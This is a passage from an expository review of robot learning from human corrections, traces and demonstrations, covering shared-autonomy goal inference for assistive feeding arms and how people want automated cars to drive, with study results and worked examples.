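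To find out which values count as low, Bobu and colleagues recorded single corrections from another 12 people, each aimed at a feature that the researchers had named. They then computed β̂ as if the robot did or did not know about that feature. Pushes that the robot's features could explain gave significantly higher values. The distributions of β̂ for the two cases let the robot work out a number w between 0 and 1, in effect the probability that its features explain a new push. It scales the usual update by that number:

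θ′ = θ + αw(Φ(intended) − Φ(planned))

With w = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and with w = 0 the weights don't change. If w were 0.1 for each twist in the mug example, four corrections would move the weight on height only from −2 to −1.84. The arm would stay on the low route, with the mug still tilted. The method limits the harm from a push the robot can't explain, but it doesn't teach the robot what the push was for.

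In the user study, 12 people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, corrected a JACO arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the feature they had to correct was missing from the robot's list. Everyone used both the ordinary and the scaled update, without knowing how either worked. When the feature was missing, the scaled update produced motions whose features were significantly closer to those of the desired path (p = 0.001), and the weights shifted around less. When the feature was on the list, Bobu and colleagues found no significant difference, although a study of this size could miss a small disadvantage. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the scaled update, but they rated the two updates about equally on completing the task and on understanding what they wanted.

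The robot can't tell from a low β̂ why a push fits badly, because a clumsy push about a feature it has looks much like a precise push about one it lacks. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate a wrong list of features from a wrong model of the person. Adding features makes misspecification harder to detect, because some combination of them will fit almost any single push. The robot then needs many varied corrections to find that no combination fits them all.

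### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that detects a missing feature can ask the person to teach it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), when the robot's confidence estimate β̂ falls below a threshold, it asks for feature traces, which are inputs that each show only one feature. To teach "near the laptop", the person puts the gripper above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance is comfortable. The person repeats this in several directions and from several heights.

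A neural network learns the feature from these traces, taking as input a raw description of the scene, such as the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects. Since the feature should weaken all along a trace, any two points on it give a comparison in which the earlier point has the higher value. A trace of 39 points, the average in the experiments, yields 741 comparisons, so ten traces yield over 7,000. The network fits them with the noisily rational formula, using the feature's value in place of the reward, so brief movements the wrong way by a shaky hand have little effect. Because comparisons within a trace don't put different traces on the same scale, the method also labels all the starting points as equal to one another, and does the same for the end points.

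The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero. It goes back to the push it couldn't explain, applies the usual update rule with the longer list, and replans.

Bobu and colleagues compared this method with learning a whole reward from raw states. They trained a neural network on demonstrations, using a version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and also gave it the features the robot already knew. In three tasks with one feature missing, an expert provided up to ten traces or ten demonstrations. The rewards built from traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations were longer and gave the network more data points. The network's rewards did not improve consistently with more demonstrations. One likely reason is that the network has to learn from demonstrations both what matters and how to trade it off. Demonstrations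 also show mostly good states, whereas a trace starts in a bad one.

They then tested whether other people could give useful traces. Because of the pandemic, the 12 participants, all with technical backgrounds, dragged a simulated arm with a cursor. After practising on one feature, each gave ten traces for three others. The learned features were far better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.096). Rewards built on these features also beat the rival method, which was trained on expert demonstrations with a real arm, although the weights came from expert corrections.

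The researchers told participants which features to teach, but an owner at home would have to work that out herself. Someone who wants the arm to move "comfortably" may have no idea where a trace should start. The method also still relied partly on an engineer. When the network received both positions and orientations, it picked up accidental correlations between them, so Bobu and colleagues trained it on one or the other. Someone therefore had to know beforehand whether the missing feature concerned the cup's position or its orientation.

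*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to cases with no correction to start from. The person first teaches the features one at a time with traces, then demonstrates the full task to show how they combine.

### Features the teaching neglected

A robot can have a feature on its list and still give it the wrong weight because the person paid little attention to it while teaching. For example, people demonstrating how to carry a knife through a kitchen may reliably avoid the stove but sometimes pass close to a bystander. Merker and colleagues call a feature like distance from the bystander underspecified. They have the robot ask comparison questions instead of requesting more demonstrations, because the person has already struggled to show that feature.

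The robot first sorts its features into three groups. It uses the variance in the teaching data to tell well-taught features from underspecified ones. To find irrelevant features, it asks a large language model ten times whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task, and takes the majority answer. It then edits the belief it formed from the demonstrations, keeping what it learned about well-taught features, discarding what it learned about underspecified ones, and holding the weights of irrelevant ones near zero.

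The robot chooses its questions based on the edited belief. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the underspecified features, so the motions it shows differ mainly in those. Without the edit, the robot would start out confident in weights that came from careless teaching and would use its first questions to correct them.

In simulations of an arm carrying a utensil or a coffee cup, the edited belief gave rewards 13.0% higher on average than the standard method after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene where the simulated teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. The robot can also misclassify a well-taught feature as underspecified. If it does, it discards good information and does worse until the answers replace it.

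In the study with 12 people, the edited belief alone improved the learned reward about as much as telling people which feature the robot was unsure about, and doing both improved it by more than the sum of the two gains. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer and cut the workload rating from about 25 to 17 out of 100. Participants did not significantly prefer these explanations, though, and one was not sure "how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others. The careless demonstrations came from a simulated teacher who ignored one feature completely, while real teachers neglect features less completely. The study also gave the robot the correct grouping of features, so it tested the questions but not the diagnosis.

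### Learning without a feature list

Mehta and Losey do not require a list of features. Their reward model is a neural network that scores each state of the arm and the objects directly, and it learns from demonstrations, corrections and comparisons together. To combine them, they turn demonstrations and corrections into comparisons between motions. For a demonstration, the program generates nearby alternatives by adding smooth random bends to the person's path, and trains the network to score the original path higher. For a correction, it trains the network to score the corrected stretch higher than both the robot's original stretch and bent versions of the correction. The training loss is the sum over all three types of input, so the person can use whichever she likes.

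The robot trains three such networks on the same data and averages their scores. When the networks disagree about which of two motions is better, the data isn't enough to decide, so the robot can show the person both motions and ask which is better. A trajectory optimiser then finds the path with the highest average score, so the robot doesn't have to learn by trial and error next to a person, as it would with reinforcement learning.

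Fifteen people tested the method on a real arm, five on each of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, moving while keeping away from the user, and scooping and pouring. Each taught the robot from scratch with two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. They also taught it with three rival methods that learned without features from six inputs. One, behaviour cloning, copied the person's actions directly, and the other two learned rewards and then a policy. Mehta and Losey's method was significantly better than all three at keeping away from the user. On the other two tasks it beat the reward-learning methods but was not significantly better than behaviour cloning. Participants rated it the best learner, though waiting time may have influenced them, since teaching took about 10 minutes with it and more than 15 with the reward-learning methods.

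The method can train a neural network on only six inputs because the generated alternatives supply most of the training data. Using them assumes that any bend in the person's path makes the path worse, even a bend she wouldn't have minded.

In a further experiment, Mehta and Losey tested what their network gains and loses by not relying on features. They compared it with the ordinary update rule on a fixed list of features and with the feature-teaching method of Bobu and colleagues, and they varied which features the robot had at the start. Ten simulated people each gave 20 inputs to a real arm in three tasks, where the reward depended on reaching a goal and on how the arm got there.

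| Features the robot had | Network against fixed list | Network against feature teaching |
|---|---|---|
| All | Similar for table and laptop, worse for cup angle | Similar for table, worse for laptop and cup angle |
| Only the goal | Similar for table, better for laptop and cup angle | Better in all three |
| None | Better in all three | Better in all three |

When the list was complete, the network had the same features among its inputs but still had to learn which ones to use, so it started out worse. In the simulation of 500 people, DemPref also beat the network when given all three features and lost when one was missing. A robot therefore learns more from each push by using the features directly, if its designer is sure the list is complete. But a person's wishes are hard to list in advance, and in these tests leaving out one feature was usually enough to give the network the advantage.

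The result for feature teaching is surprising because the method received ten traces for each missing feature on top of the 20 inputs. Bobu and colleagues had found that learning features from traces worked better than training a network on raw states, but their network learned only from demonstrations. Mehta and Losey's network also learned from corrections and thousands of generated alternatives. Mehta and Losey used simulated teachers, so their comparison can't show which kind of teaching is easier for people.

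Mehta and Losey's network also depends on the person's inputs being better, on average, than the alternatives. If someone can't reach the far side of a table, her demonstrations will all stop short, and the network will learn to stop there too. She could still recognise a path that reaches the far side when the robot shows her one, so Mehta and Losey suggest using comparisons to detect and correct this kind of bias, though they have not yet built a version that does so.

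## Inferring the user's goal while sharing control of an assistive arm

People who cannot use their own arms can steer a robot arm instead, often one mounted on a wheelchair. Eating is one of the tasks they most need it for. Nearly one million American adults need help eating because of a physical disability, according to *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, 2020).

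In shared autonomy, the user steers the arm throughout and a program adds its own commands to hers, whereas in the previous sections the robot moved by itself and the person stepped in to correct it. The program usually has to infer a goal, such as which piece of food on a plate she wants, instead of the weights on a list of features.

### Six directions and two axes

To spear a bite of food, the user has to bring the fork above it and point the tines down. That requires controlling three directions of movement and three of rotation, but a typical joystick has only two axes. The usual solution is to divide the six directions into three modes of two, with a button to switch between them. A movement that a human arm makes in one sweep becomes a series of small ones with button presses in between. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation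 and Teaming*, cite interviews in which people who own such arms said they generally did not try to eat with them because it took too much effort.

A program can move the arm in all six directions at once, but it can't finish the movement without knowing which bite the user wants. She could tell it aloud, which would work for three bites on a plate. Other choices, such as where to set down a cup or how large a piece to cut, are continuous and hard to put into words. Javdani and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people and robots worked together less effectively when the people had to state their goals. They therefore infer the goal from the user's joystick input.

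### Reading the goal from the joystick

The program assumes that the user is noisily rational about reaching her goal and that she ignores any assistance when she chooses her inputs. This research counts costs instead of rewards, so lower is better. For each goal g, the program estimates how probable a joystick input u would be if g were what she wanted:

P(u | x, g) ≈ exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u))

Here x is the position of the fork and V_g(x) is the lowest cost of reaching g from there. Q_g(x, u) is the cost if she makes the input u now and steers perfectly afterwards. The difference between them is the extra cost of making that input, so inputs that lead efficiently to g are the most probable. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal.

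Suppose there are two bites on the plate, one to the left and one to the right, and three possible movements with these costs:

| Movement | Cost if she wants the left bite | Cost if she wants the right bite |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 4 | 4 |
| Left | 3 | 6 |
| Right | 6 | 3 |

If she pushes left, she wastes 0 if she wants the left bite and 3 if she wants the right one. The two factors are exp(0) = 1 and exp(−3) ≈ 0.05, so the probability of the left bite rises from 50% to about 95%. If she pushes forward, she wastes 1 in either case and the odds stay even. In the real system each input changes the odds much less, because the program updates them 50 times a second.

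Only the user's inputs count as evidence of their goal. Some earlier methods inferred the goal by comparing the arm's starting position with its current one, which works when only the user is moving the arm. With assistance, the robot would treat its own movement towards a goal as a sign that the user wanted that goal, and it would become more and more confident without any new evidence from the user.

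### Blending two commands

The standard way to use these probabilities is to predict the most likely goal and then assist towards it. Dragan and Srinivasa gave this approach its usual form in 2013:

a = α·robot + (1 − α)·human

Both commands are velocities, and α is the robot's share of control, which rises with its confidence. At α = 0 the user steers alone, and at α = 1 the robot takes over. Dragan and Srinivasa showed that many other kinds of assistance, including automatic takeover, are blends with a particular rule for choosing α. In the version that Javdani and colleagues tested, the confidence is max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the nearest target and D is a fixed threshold, so the robot doesn't help when every target is farther away than D.

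Blending is simple and fast, but it doesn't ensure that the combined command makes sense. If the user steers left around a glass while the robot steers right, averaging their commands sends the arm into the glass.

Blending also holds back help until the robot is confident about the user's goal. In Javdani and colleagues' feeding study, blending assisted only 31% of the time on average, and the robot took an average of 29.4 seconds to become confident for the first time. The hard part of the task was turning the fork to point downwards, which came at the start, before the robot could infer from the user's inputs which bite she wanted. She had done most of the difficult steering by the time help arrived.

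### Hindsight optimization

Javdani and colleagues have the robot help before it has settled on a single goal. For each possible movement, their program averages the cost over all the goals, weighted by how likely each one is, and picks the movement with the lowest average. They call this hindsight optimization. It is the QMDP shortcut from the first section, which plans as if the robot will learn the goal at the next step.

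When the two bites in the example are equally likely, moving forward has an expected cost of 4, while moving left or right costs (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5. The robot therefore moves forward, which helps whichever bite the user wants. If p is the probability that she wants the left bite, moving left costs 3p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − 3p, which is less than 4 when p is greater than two thirds. After she pushes left, p is 0.95, so moving left costs 3.15 and the robot turns that way.

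In the real system, every step has the same cost far from a target, and close to the target the cost falls steadily with distance, because people tend to move fast and then slow down to align the gripper. The robot uses the same rule for its own movements. When it is far from every bite, it moves towards all of them in proportion to their probability, and it helps less as it nears a likely one, so the user can adjust the final position. When a goal has several acceptable end positions, such as the many ways a hand can grasp a ball, the program uses the one with the lowest cost. To estimate future costs, it assumes that the user will let go of the joystick and the robot will finish alone, which is wrong but makes the calculation fast.

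Averaging over the possible goals doesn't always produce useful help. When the hand is directly between two objects, no movement brings it closer to both, and the robot has to wait for the user to push one way. Jeon, Losey and Sadigh add up the directions to all the goals, each weighted by its probability, so their robot moves toward the centre of the food items before the user gives any input.

The robot also changes what the joystick does. A neural network learns from demonstrations to turn the joystick's two axes into coordinated movements of all seven joints, and the meaning of the axes depends on how confident the robot is about the user's goal. At first, left and right choose between pieces of food. Once the goal is clear, the same inputs control how the fork cuts or stabs. A user who changes her mind could then be stuck at the wrong piece, so the training rewards mappings that still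 let her move towards every goal.

### Grasping and feeding

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* compared hindsight optimization with blending in 2015. Ten participants, all with experience in robotics, used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. They finished faster with hindsight optimization (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021). The differences were larger in trials that took more time and effort with blending.

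But participants didn't prefer hindsight optimization. On a scale from 1 (preferred blending) to 7 (preferred hindsight optimization), their average was 2.90, though with ten people the difference from the neutral score of 4 was not significant. They felt significantly more in control with blending (p = 0.007). One person who had become faster with practice still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own" when using hindsight optimization. Joystick recordings suggest one reason for these preferences. Some people who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot control most of the movement and only nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the assistance, so the robot was probably taking a route they would not have chosen.

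The 2017 feeding study used a harder task and a commercial assistive arm, the Kinova Mico. Javdani and colleagues asked 23 able-bodied people aged 19 to 59 to steer a fork to one of three bites, using a two-axis joystick with three control modes. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: steering directly, blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy, in which the robot picked a bite itself. The researchers measured only the steering, since the robot always did the spearing and serving. They excluded one participant who had not understood the instructions.

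People speared the intended bite more often with hindsight optimization than with direct steering (p = 0.021) or blending (p = 0.0498, barely significant), and they were faster and switched modes less. They took 18.5 seconds on average with hindsight optimization, less time than blending needed to become confident about their goal. Eight of the 22 people never switched modes with hindsight optimization. Blending reduced joystick movement compared with direct steering but did not significantly improve success, time or mode switches.

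In the feeding task, people liked hindsight optimization more than blending (p = 0.012) and ranked it higher (p = 0.006), although they again felt less in control. Javdani and colleagues think that people will give up some control to avoid a tedious step. In the grasping task, blending turned the hand at the end, when the robot had already inferred which object the user wanted, but in the feeding task the user had to turn the fork herself before blending could help. The two studies also differed in their robots, joysticks and participants, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

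Full autonomy was the fastest method, but people tended to rank it below direct steering, although the difference was not significant. The robot chose the bite, so it could bring the wrong food. One participant said that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". With hindsight optimization, when the camera misjudged where a bite was, the user could see the error and try to correct it, but the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place.

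People also judged mistakes differently depending on whether they or the algorithm had made them. Of the eight whose fork missed at least once under full autonomy, five commented on the algorithm's failure. Of the nineteen who missed at least once when steering directly, only two commented on their own performance. The others tended to blame the system, the joystick or their view of the plate.

### Wrapping gifts beside a robot

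The same calculation can help a robot stay out of someone's way. In the third study by Javdani and colleagues, a person tied ribbons around four boxes while a two-armed robot called HERB stamped them. Instead of using joystick input, the robot tracked the person's hands, inferred which box they would wrap next and worked on another one. Each of the 28 participants tried three versions of the robot, and the researchers excluded two people for not following directions. One version stamped the boxes in a fixed random order. Another waited until it was 50% sure of the person's next box and then committed to a different one. The third used hindsight optimization and could change its plan at any time.

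| Robot's strategy | Robot finished its part | Whole task | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 46.4 s | 58.6 s | 12 of 26 |
| Predict, then commit | 56.7 s | 60.6 s | 8 of 26 |
| Hindsight optimization | 64.6 s | 65.9 s | 0 of 26 |

A collision meant the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the person's. Hindsight optimization avoided every collision, but the task took significantly longer than with either alternative, partly because the other versions could use a better motion planner. People waited less for the robot than with the fixed order, 0.46 seconds compared with 1.62. Their ratings did not depend on the method, but they were lower after a collision.

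### When the goal is not on the list

Both blending and hindsight optimization assume that the user's goal is on the robot's list. If it isn't, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the listed goals. Suppose the list has two goals and the user steers towards a third object. The user's movements may fit one listed goal badly and the other even worse, and the robot will then become almost certain of the first. In a simulation in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021), an arm moved directly to an unlisted goal, and the probability of one listed goal quickly approached 1. A robot that set its share of control by that probability would have taken all control from the user.

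Zurek and colleagues instead ask how well each goal explains the user's steering on its own. They adapt the idea from the previous section of estimating the rationality coefficient β to detect misspecification. For each goal, the estimate is:

β̂ = tk / (2(λ + waste))

where t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of values in each command, one per joint. The waste is how much more the user's path will cost than the best path from the start, even if she steers perfectly from now on. The constant λ comes from a prior and keeps β̂ from becoming infinite when nothing is wasted.

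The robot takes β̂ for the most likely goal and gives the user 1/β̂ of the control, or all of it if β̂ is below 1. Take ten time steps, seven joints and λ = 1. If the user has wasted 4, β̂ is 70/10 = 7 and she keeps a seventh of the control. If she has wasted 69, β̂ is 0.5 and she keeps all of it. When every goal has a low β̂, the robot can also ask her to demonstrate what she wants. It then uses a version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to learn a cost function from the demonstrations, and adds that function to its list.

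Because of the pandemic, Zurek and colleagues tested this in a simulator, where 11 people from a university campus, most with technical backgrounds, steered a JACO arm with a keyboard. When the goal was on the robot's list, the confidence-based method was about as good as blending and better than no assistance. When the goal or the pouring task was not on the list, blending pulled people towards a listed goal near their route. The confidence-based method let them steer, which took less effort than blending (p = 0.0005) and kept them closer to the intended path (p = 0.005). However, it was only as good as no assistance on these tasks, and participants gave it low ratings. After five demonstrations of each new task, the robot could help, and people needed less effort than when steering unassisted. The gain was clearer for pouring than for reaching a new place.

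The method assumes that a user who knows what she wants steers fairly well. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can mistake very noisy steering towards a listed goal for a new task. A person with a tremor might therefore lose help when she needs it.

In *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021), the robot learns the user's tasks from repeated use instead of choosing from a list of possible goals. It records how she steers and trains a network to recognise a familiar task and continue it as she did before. A second network, trained to distinguish her recorded movements from distorted copies, estimates how familiar her current movement is. If the movement is unfamiliar, the robot returns control to her. The approach relies on many repetitions of the same tasks, such as opening the fridge, and it gives no help the first time.

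### Goals proposed by a language model

A newer approach uses a model trained on large amounts of text or images to guess what people might want to do with the objects in front of them. CASPER (Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. According to *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), CASPER guesses a skill and an object from the user's recent steering, and once the guess is confirmed, the robot performs the skill by itself. CASPER doesn't need a list of goals, but it needs a library of skills that covers them, and it acts on one guess at a time.

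Fu and colleagues use a particle filter, which keeps a set of weighted guesses about the user's goal, called particles, and revises them as the task goes on. A program describes the scene in words, and a language model proposes goals such as "open the oven", taking into account which goals the user has already completed or rejected. The program requests many proposals at once and groups those that mean the same thing. It stops requesting more when the share of proposals that appeared only once is 5% or less, a sign that new proposals would mostly repeat old ones. Each goal starts with a weight based on how often the model proposed it.

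The joystick then changes the weights. For each goal, the program compares the direction of the user's input, averaged over a second, with the direction in which the robot would move for that goal:

P(human | goal) ∝ exp(β(similarity + 1))

The similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. If every goal has a similarity below zero, the robot leaves the steering to the user and the language model proposes new goals. When one goal's weight exceeds 0.8, the robot starts to assist, but only with α = 0.1, so the user can always override it. The user also controls the gripper throughout. The language model writes the code that produces the robot's movements and later revises it using recordings of how the user steered.

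In the study, 12 people from a university campus, six of them with robot experience, used a joystick to do tabletop tasks in three scenes. The researchers compared the particle filter with direct steering, CASPER, and SAPS, which blends the user's steering with a large pretrained robot policy. For the first two scenes, they gave the particle filter and CASPER the same skill library and trained SAPS on examples of the tasks. None of the methods had been prepared for the tasks in the third scene, so the particle filter started with no skills there and the user had to steer the whole way at first. After three rounds, everyone using the particle filter completed the tasks within the 90-second limit, while about 67% of attempts with SAPS did so.

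Eleven of the twelve participants preferred the particle filter, and the other preferred direct steering. The particle filter was no faster than direct steering, and success rates were similar, but people spent less time working the joystick with it. They complained that SAPS often resisted their inputs and that CASPER kept interrupting with wrong guesses. Fu and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, so CASPER's results depend on how well their version worked.

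The method still assumes that the language model's output will include the user's goal and that the robot can recognise and locate the objects. The study tested only the first assumption, because the researchers put printed markers on the objects to keep recognition errors out of the comparison. A cluttered kitchen would be a harder test of both assumptions.

### How much control users want

All these methods aim to save the user time or effort, but some users may care more about doing the task themselves. Javdani and colleagues report that in a study Kim and colleagues published in 2012, people with spinal cord injuries who used an assistive arm preferred to have more control, and tasks took about as long either way. The study therefore doesn't show how much time people would give up for control.

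One explanation, from *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022), is that people need both to act for themselves and to succeed at difficult things. A disability limits how often they can do either, so steering a robot by hand can meet a need that an automatic robot can't. The paper also reports that users' satisfaction hardly depended on performance when they steered manually, but fell sharply when an automatic robot made mistakes. How people assigned blame in the feeding study fits this pattern. If this pattern holds generally, users will prefer automatic help only when it is considerably more reliable than their own steering.

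In research on feeding robots, Karim et al. (2023) also cite several studies that found users don't always prefer full autonomy. Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, studied people with mobility impairments and found signs that those with milder limitations expected more of the robot. Someone who can still manage part of a meal may be harder to satisfy than someone who can't lift a spoon, so conclusions drawn from a study of disabled users can still be wrong for some of them.

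Able-bodied participants are an even weaker guide. They can use their own hands again after the study, and they have not spent years depending on a joystick or a caregiver. Their physical performance can also differ. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), three able-bodied people and eight people with motor impairments ate yogurt with the same robot's help, and the time the two groups took differed significantly (p = 0.0004).

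The eight people with impairments rated their independence at 4.5 out of 5 with that robot, compared with 3.25 for the way they normally ate. The able-bodied participants in the joystick studies were instead comparing one way of steering with another. So a robot that leaves the user little to steer might feel like a loss of control to an able-bodied tester but a gain in independence to someone who can't eat alone.

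## Learning how people want an automated car to drive

Two cars can make the same trip safely with very different driving styles. One follows closely and overtakes as soon as it can, while the other leaves a long gap and waits. An automated car also needs a style, and its owner's everyday driving seems to be ideal data for choosing one. A program could record that driving and infer the reward function behind it.

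In *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (2015), Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard learned people's driving styles from how they drove manually. They described driving by features such as acceleration, speed and distance to other cars, and used inverse reinforcement learning to find the feature weights that best explained each person's driving. A planner could then use those weights to drive the car. With data from real drivers, the method reproduced different styles.

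A driver may not want an automated car to drive the way she does. Suppose she usually drives 1.2 seconds behind the car ahead, but as a passenger would feel comfortable only at 2 seconds. The noisily rational model treats her driving as an imperfect attempt at what she wants, so more recordings of it only make the program more certain of 1.2 seconds.

### Riding with one's own driving

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu, Yang and colleagues tested whether people want a car that copies their driving. In the first session, 15 students used a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. They practised until they felt they were driving as usual, then drove a 9.6-mile track with 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway or turning left at a traffic light.

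On a later day, the participants came back as passengers. An automated car drove them through six of the tasks, combined into four test rides, and repeated each ride in four styles. The styles were the participant's own recorded driving, another participant's driving, and an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had created by demonstration. Participants did not know that one of the styles was their own.

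In pilot tests, people had recognised their own driving from quirks of the simulator. One remembered stopping too early because the brake was tight. So the researchers adjusted the brake and steering, and smoothed out side-to-side wobble on the expressway without changing the gaps to other cars. They also changed the scenery and surrounding cars, reordered the tasks and shuffled the styles. They avoided the phrase "driving style" throughout.

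To compare driving styles, the researchers computed a defensiveness score. For each ride, they measured features such as the distance to the car ahead, the time gap during a lane change, how far before a junction the driver braked, and the top speed in a turn. They put all features on a common scale, reversed those where a higher value meant more aggressive driving, and averaged them. Thirteen of the 15 participants scored between the aggressive car and the defensive one. The other two were more defensive than the defensive car.

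After riding in each style, participants rated how much they would like it for everyday use and how similar it was to their own driving. Basu and colleagues could then compare each person's actual driving style with the style they thought was their own and the style they preferred.

On average, people preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), but they mostly preferred the style they believed was theirs. In each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they had rated most like their own driving, and the defensiveness scores of the preferred and perceived styles correlated at 0.86. However, between 46% and 67% failed to pick out their own driving in each task, and the correlation between perceived and actual style was only 0.40.

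The preference also depended on the task. People wanted a significantly more defensive car when they had to change lanes with another car approaching fast, and when stopping at a light before a left turn. In the simpler lane change, participants on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own, and several had driven more defensively than the defensive car. One of them, riding with a replay of their own lane change, complained that it left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

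### What 15 students can show

Twelve of the participants were between 18 and 24, and the other three were 30 or 31. The test behind the main result treated each person's ratings in different tasks as independent, which overstates the evidence. A cautious calculation that counts each person only once gives a 95% range of about −0.1 to 0.8 for the correlation of 0.40, and about 0.6 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.86. The ranges overlap, so it is unclear exactly how much better people know their preferences than their own driving.

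Nine of the 15 participants preferred another style to their own in at least one task, but the other six never did, so the finding describes an average. Participants could choose only among four rides, so their ideal style may not have been on offer.

The strong correlation may arise because people want a car that drives the way they think they drive, or because they enjoy a ride and then conclude that it resembles their own driving. The study asked about enjoyment and resemblance in the same interview, so it can't separate these explanations. It does show that, for at least some people and some manoeuvres, a recording of someone's driving can be a poor guide to the ride they want, which is enough to undermine a method that relies on recordings alone.

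### Later tests in moving simulators

The simulator in Basu's study did not move, so the students could not feel the car brake or turn. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) used a complete car cabin on a moving platform and studied a different aspect of style, the car's position in its lane. Ten of the 42 people recruited had to stop because of motion sickness.

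The remaining 32 participants steered along a winding rural road while an automatic system controlled the speed, and the researchers secretly recorded their driving. They then rode the same road in four driving styles, in clear weather and in rain. The passive style cornered gently and moved aside for oncoming trucks. A second style kept to the centre of the lane, a sporty one cut corners, and the fourth replayed the participant's own driving. Participants scored each ride out of ten.

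| Style | Ride comfort | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.40 | 8.34 |
| Centre of the lane | 7.92 | 7.94 |
| Replay of own driving | 7.06 | 6.96 |
| Sporty | 5.80 | 5.73 |

The passive style beat the replay on both measures (p < 0.001). Afterwards, only 18% of participants said they had clearly recognised their own driving, while 59% had noticed some resemblance and 23% none. Both findings agree with Basu and colleagues, though Haselberger and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people preferred their own style.

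However, the comparison is flawed because a replay reproduces a person's steering errors along with her style, whereas a computer controller drove the other three rides. Participants rated the car that kept to the centre of the lane as significantly more reliable than the replay, which suggests that some of them disliked imprecise steering. A smoother version of their own style might have scored better.

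How relaxed people felt depended on the situation here too. Oncoming trucks made people less relaxed during the replay, but made almost no difference in the passive car, which moved aside for them. Rain made people less relaxed in the passive and sporty cars. The replay did slightly better in rain than in clear weather, though not significantly, probably because people had driven more carefully in the rain when they recorded it.

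A car could instead start from its owner's style and adjust it. *MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) uses a neural network to summarise each driver's style in three numbers. Other parts of the network use these numbers to predict the speed she would choose, the distance she would keep and when she would change lanes. Ordinary controllers then carry out these choices within safety limits. Another part predicts her score on a questionnaire about aggressive driving. To make the car more or less aggressive, the program changes the three numbers to raise or lower the predicted score. Features that vary independently of aggression, such as the share of time in the left lane, stay about the same.

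The researchers trained the network on data from 30 people who drove on a simulated highway in light traffic, then tested it with 24 others. Each of the 24 drove first and then rode with four versions of their own style: a copy, a more cautious version, a more aggressive one, and one that changed other aspects of the style. The copy matched people's average speed with 94% accuracy and their number of lane changes with 81%. Participants rated the cautious version as less aggressive than the copy and the aggressive version as more aggressive, so the adjustment worked as intended.

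More than a quarter of the participants preferred the cautious version to the copy, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one. A car that always drove a little more defensively than its owner would therefore suit some people worse than a copy. Participants who scored high on conscientiousness in a personality questionnaire tended to rate the cautious version as more competent and trustworthy, while those who said they liked to drive fast tended to rate the aggressive version higher. The result for fast drivers contradicts earlier findings that aggressive drivers want calmer cars, and Schrum and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory. Participants also trusted a car more if it seemed to drive like them, but the correlation was only 0.16. Basu's study found a much stronger link between perceived and preferred style, though the two studies used different measures, so the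 numbers aren't directly comparable.

MAVERIC changed everyone's aggression score by the same 15 points, on a scale from 11 to 55. It can't yet work out how large the change should be for a particular person, so that information has to come from the passenger.

### Steering and speaking at once

A passenger can give feedback by briefly taking the wheel when she dislikes what the car is doing. Because she is reacting to a ride, her correction is closer to what the car needs to know than the way she drives alone. But a steering correction is as ambiguous as a push on a robot arm. Someone who steers away from traffic cones also moves off the centre of the lane, and perhaps towards a puddle. In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues have the person speak while steering and use her words to interpret the movement.

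The program sends her words to a large language model, along with the changes in the features that her steering caused, the current weights and a description of the scene. The model first marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant to what she said. In a second step it proposes a change μ to each relevant feature's weight and rates its confidence in that proposal. The program then updates each weight separately:

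θ′ = θ + (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (σ²/v + 1)

Here ΔΦ is the difference in the feature between the corrected path and the planned one. The number v sets how freely the weight can change, and it is close to zero for irrelevant features. If the words are precise, the language model is confident, so the variance σ² is almost zero and the weight changes by about μ. If they are vague, the model is less confident, so σ² is large and the formula becomes θ + vΔΦ, which is the update rule for pushes with v as the learning rate.

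Suppose the driver steers around cones, which raises the car's distance from the cones by 0.5 and its distance from the lane's centre by 0.3. Let v be 1 for relevant features and 0.01 for others, and let σ² be 0.25 for a confident proposal and 4 for an uncertain one. If the driver says nothing, each weight changes by v times the difference in its feature.

| What she says | Relevant features | Proposed change for cones | Change in cone weight | Change in off-centre weight |
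|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both | None | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| "Be careful" | Both | 0.2, uncertain | +0.44 | +0.24 |
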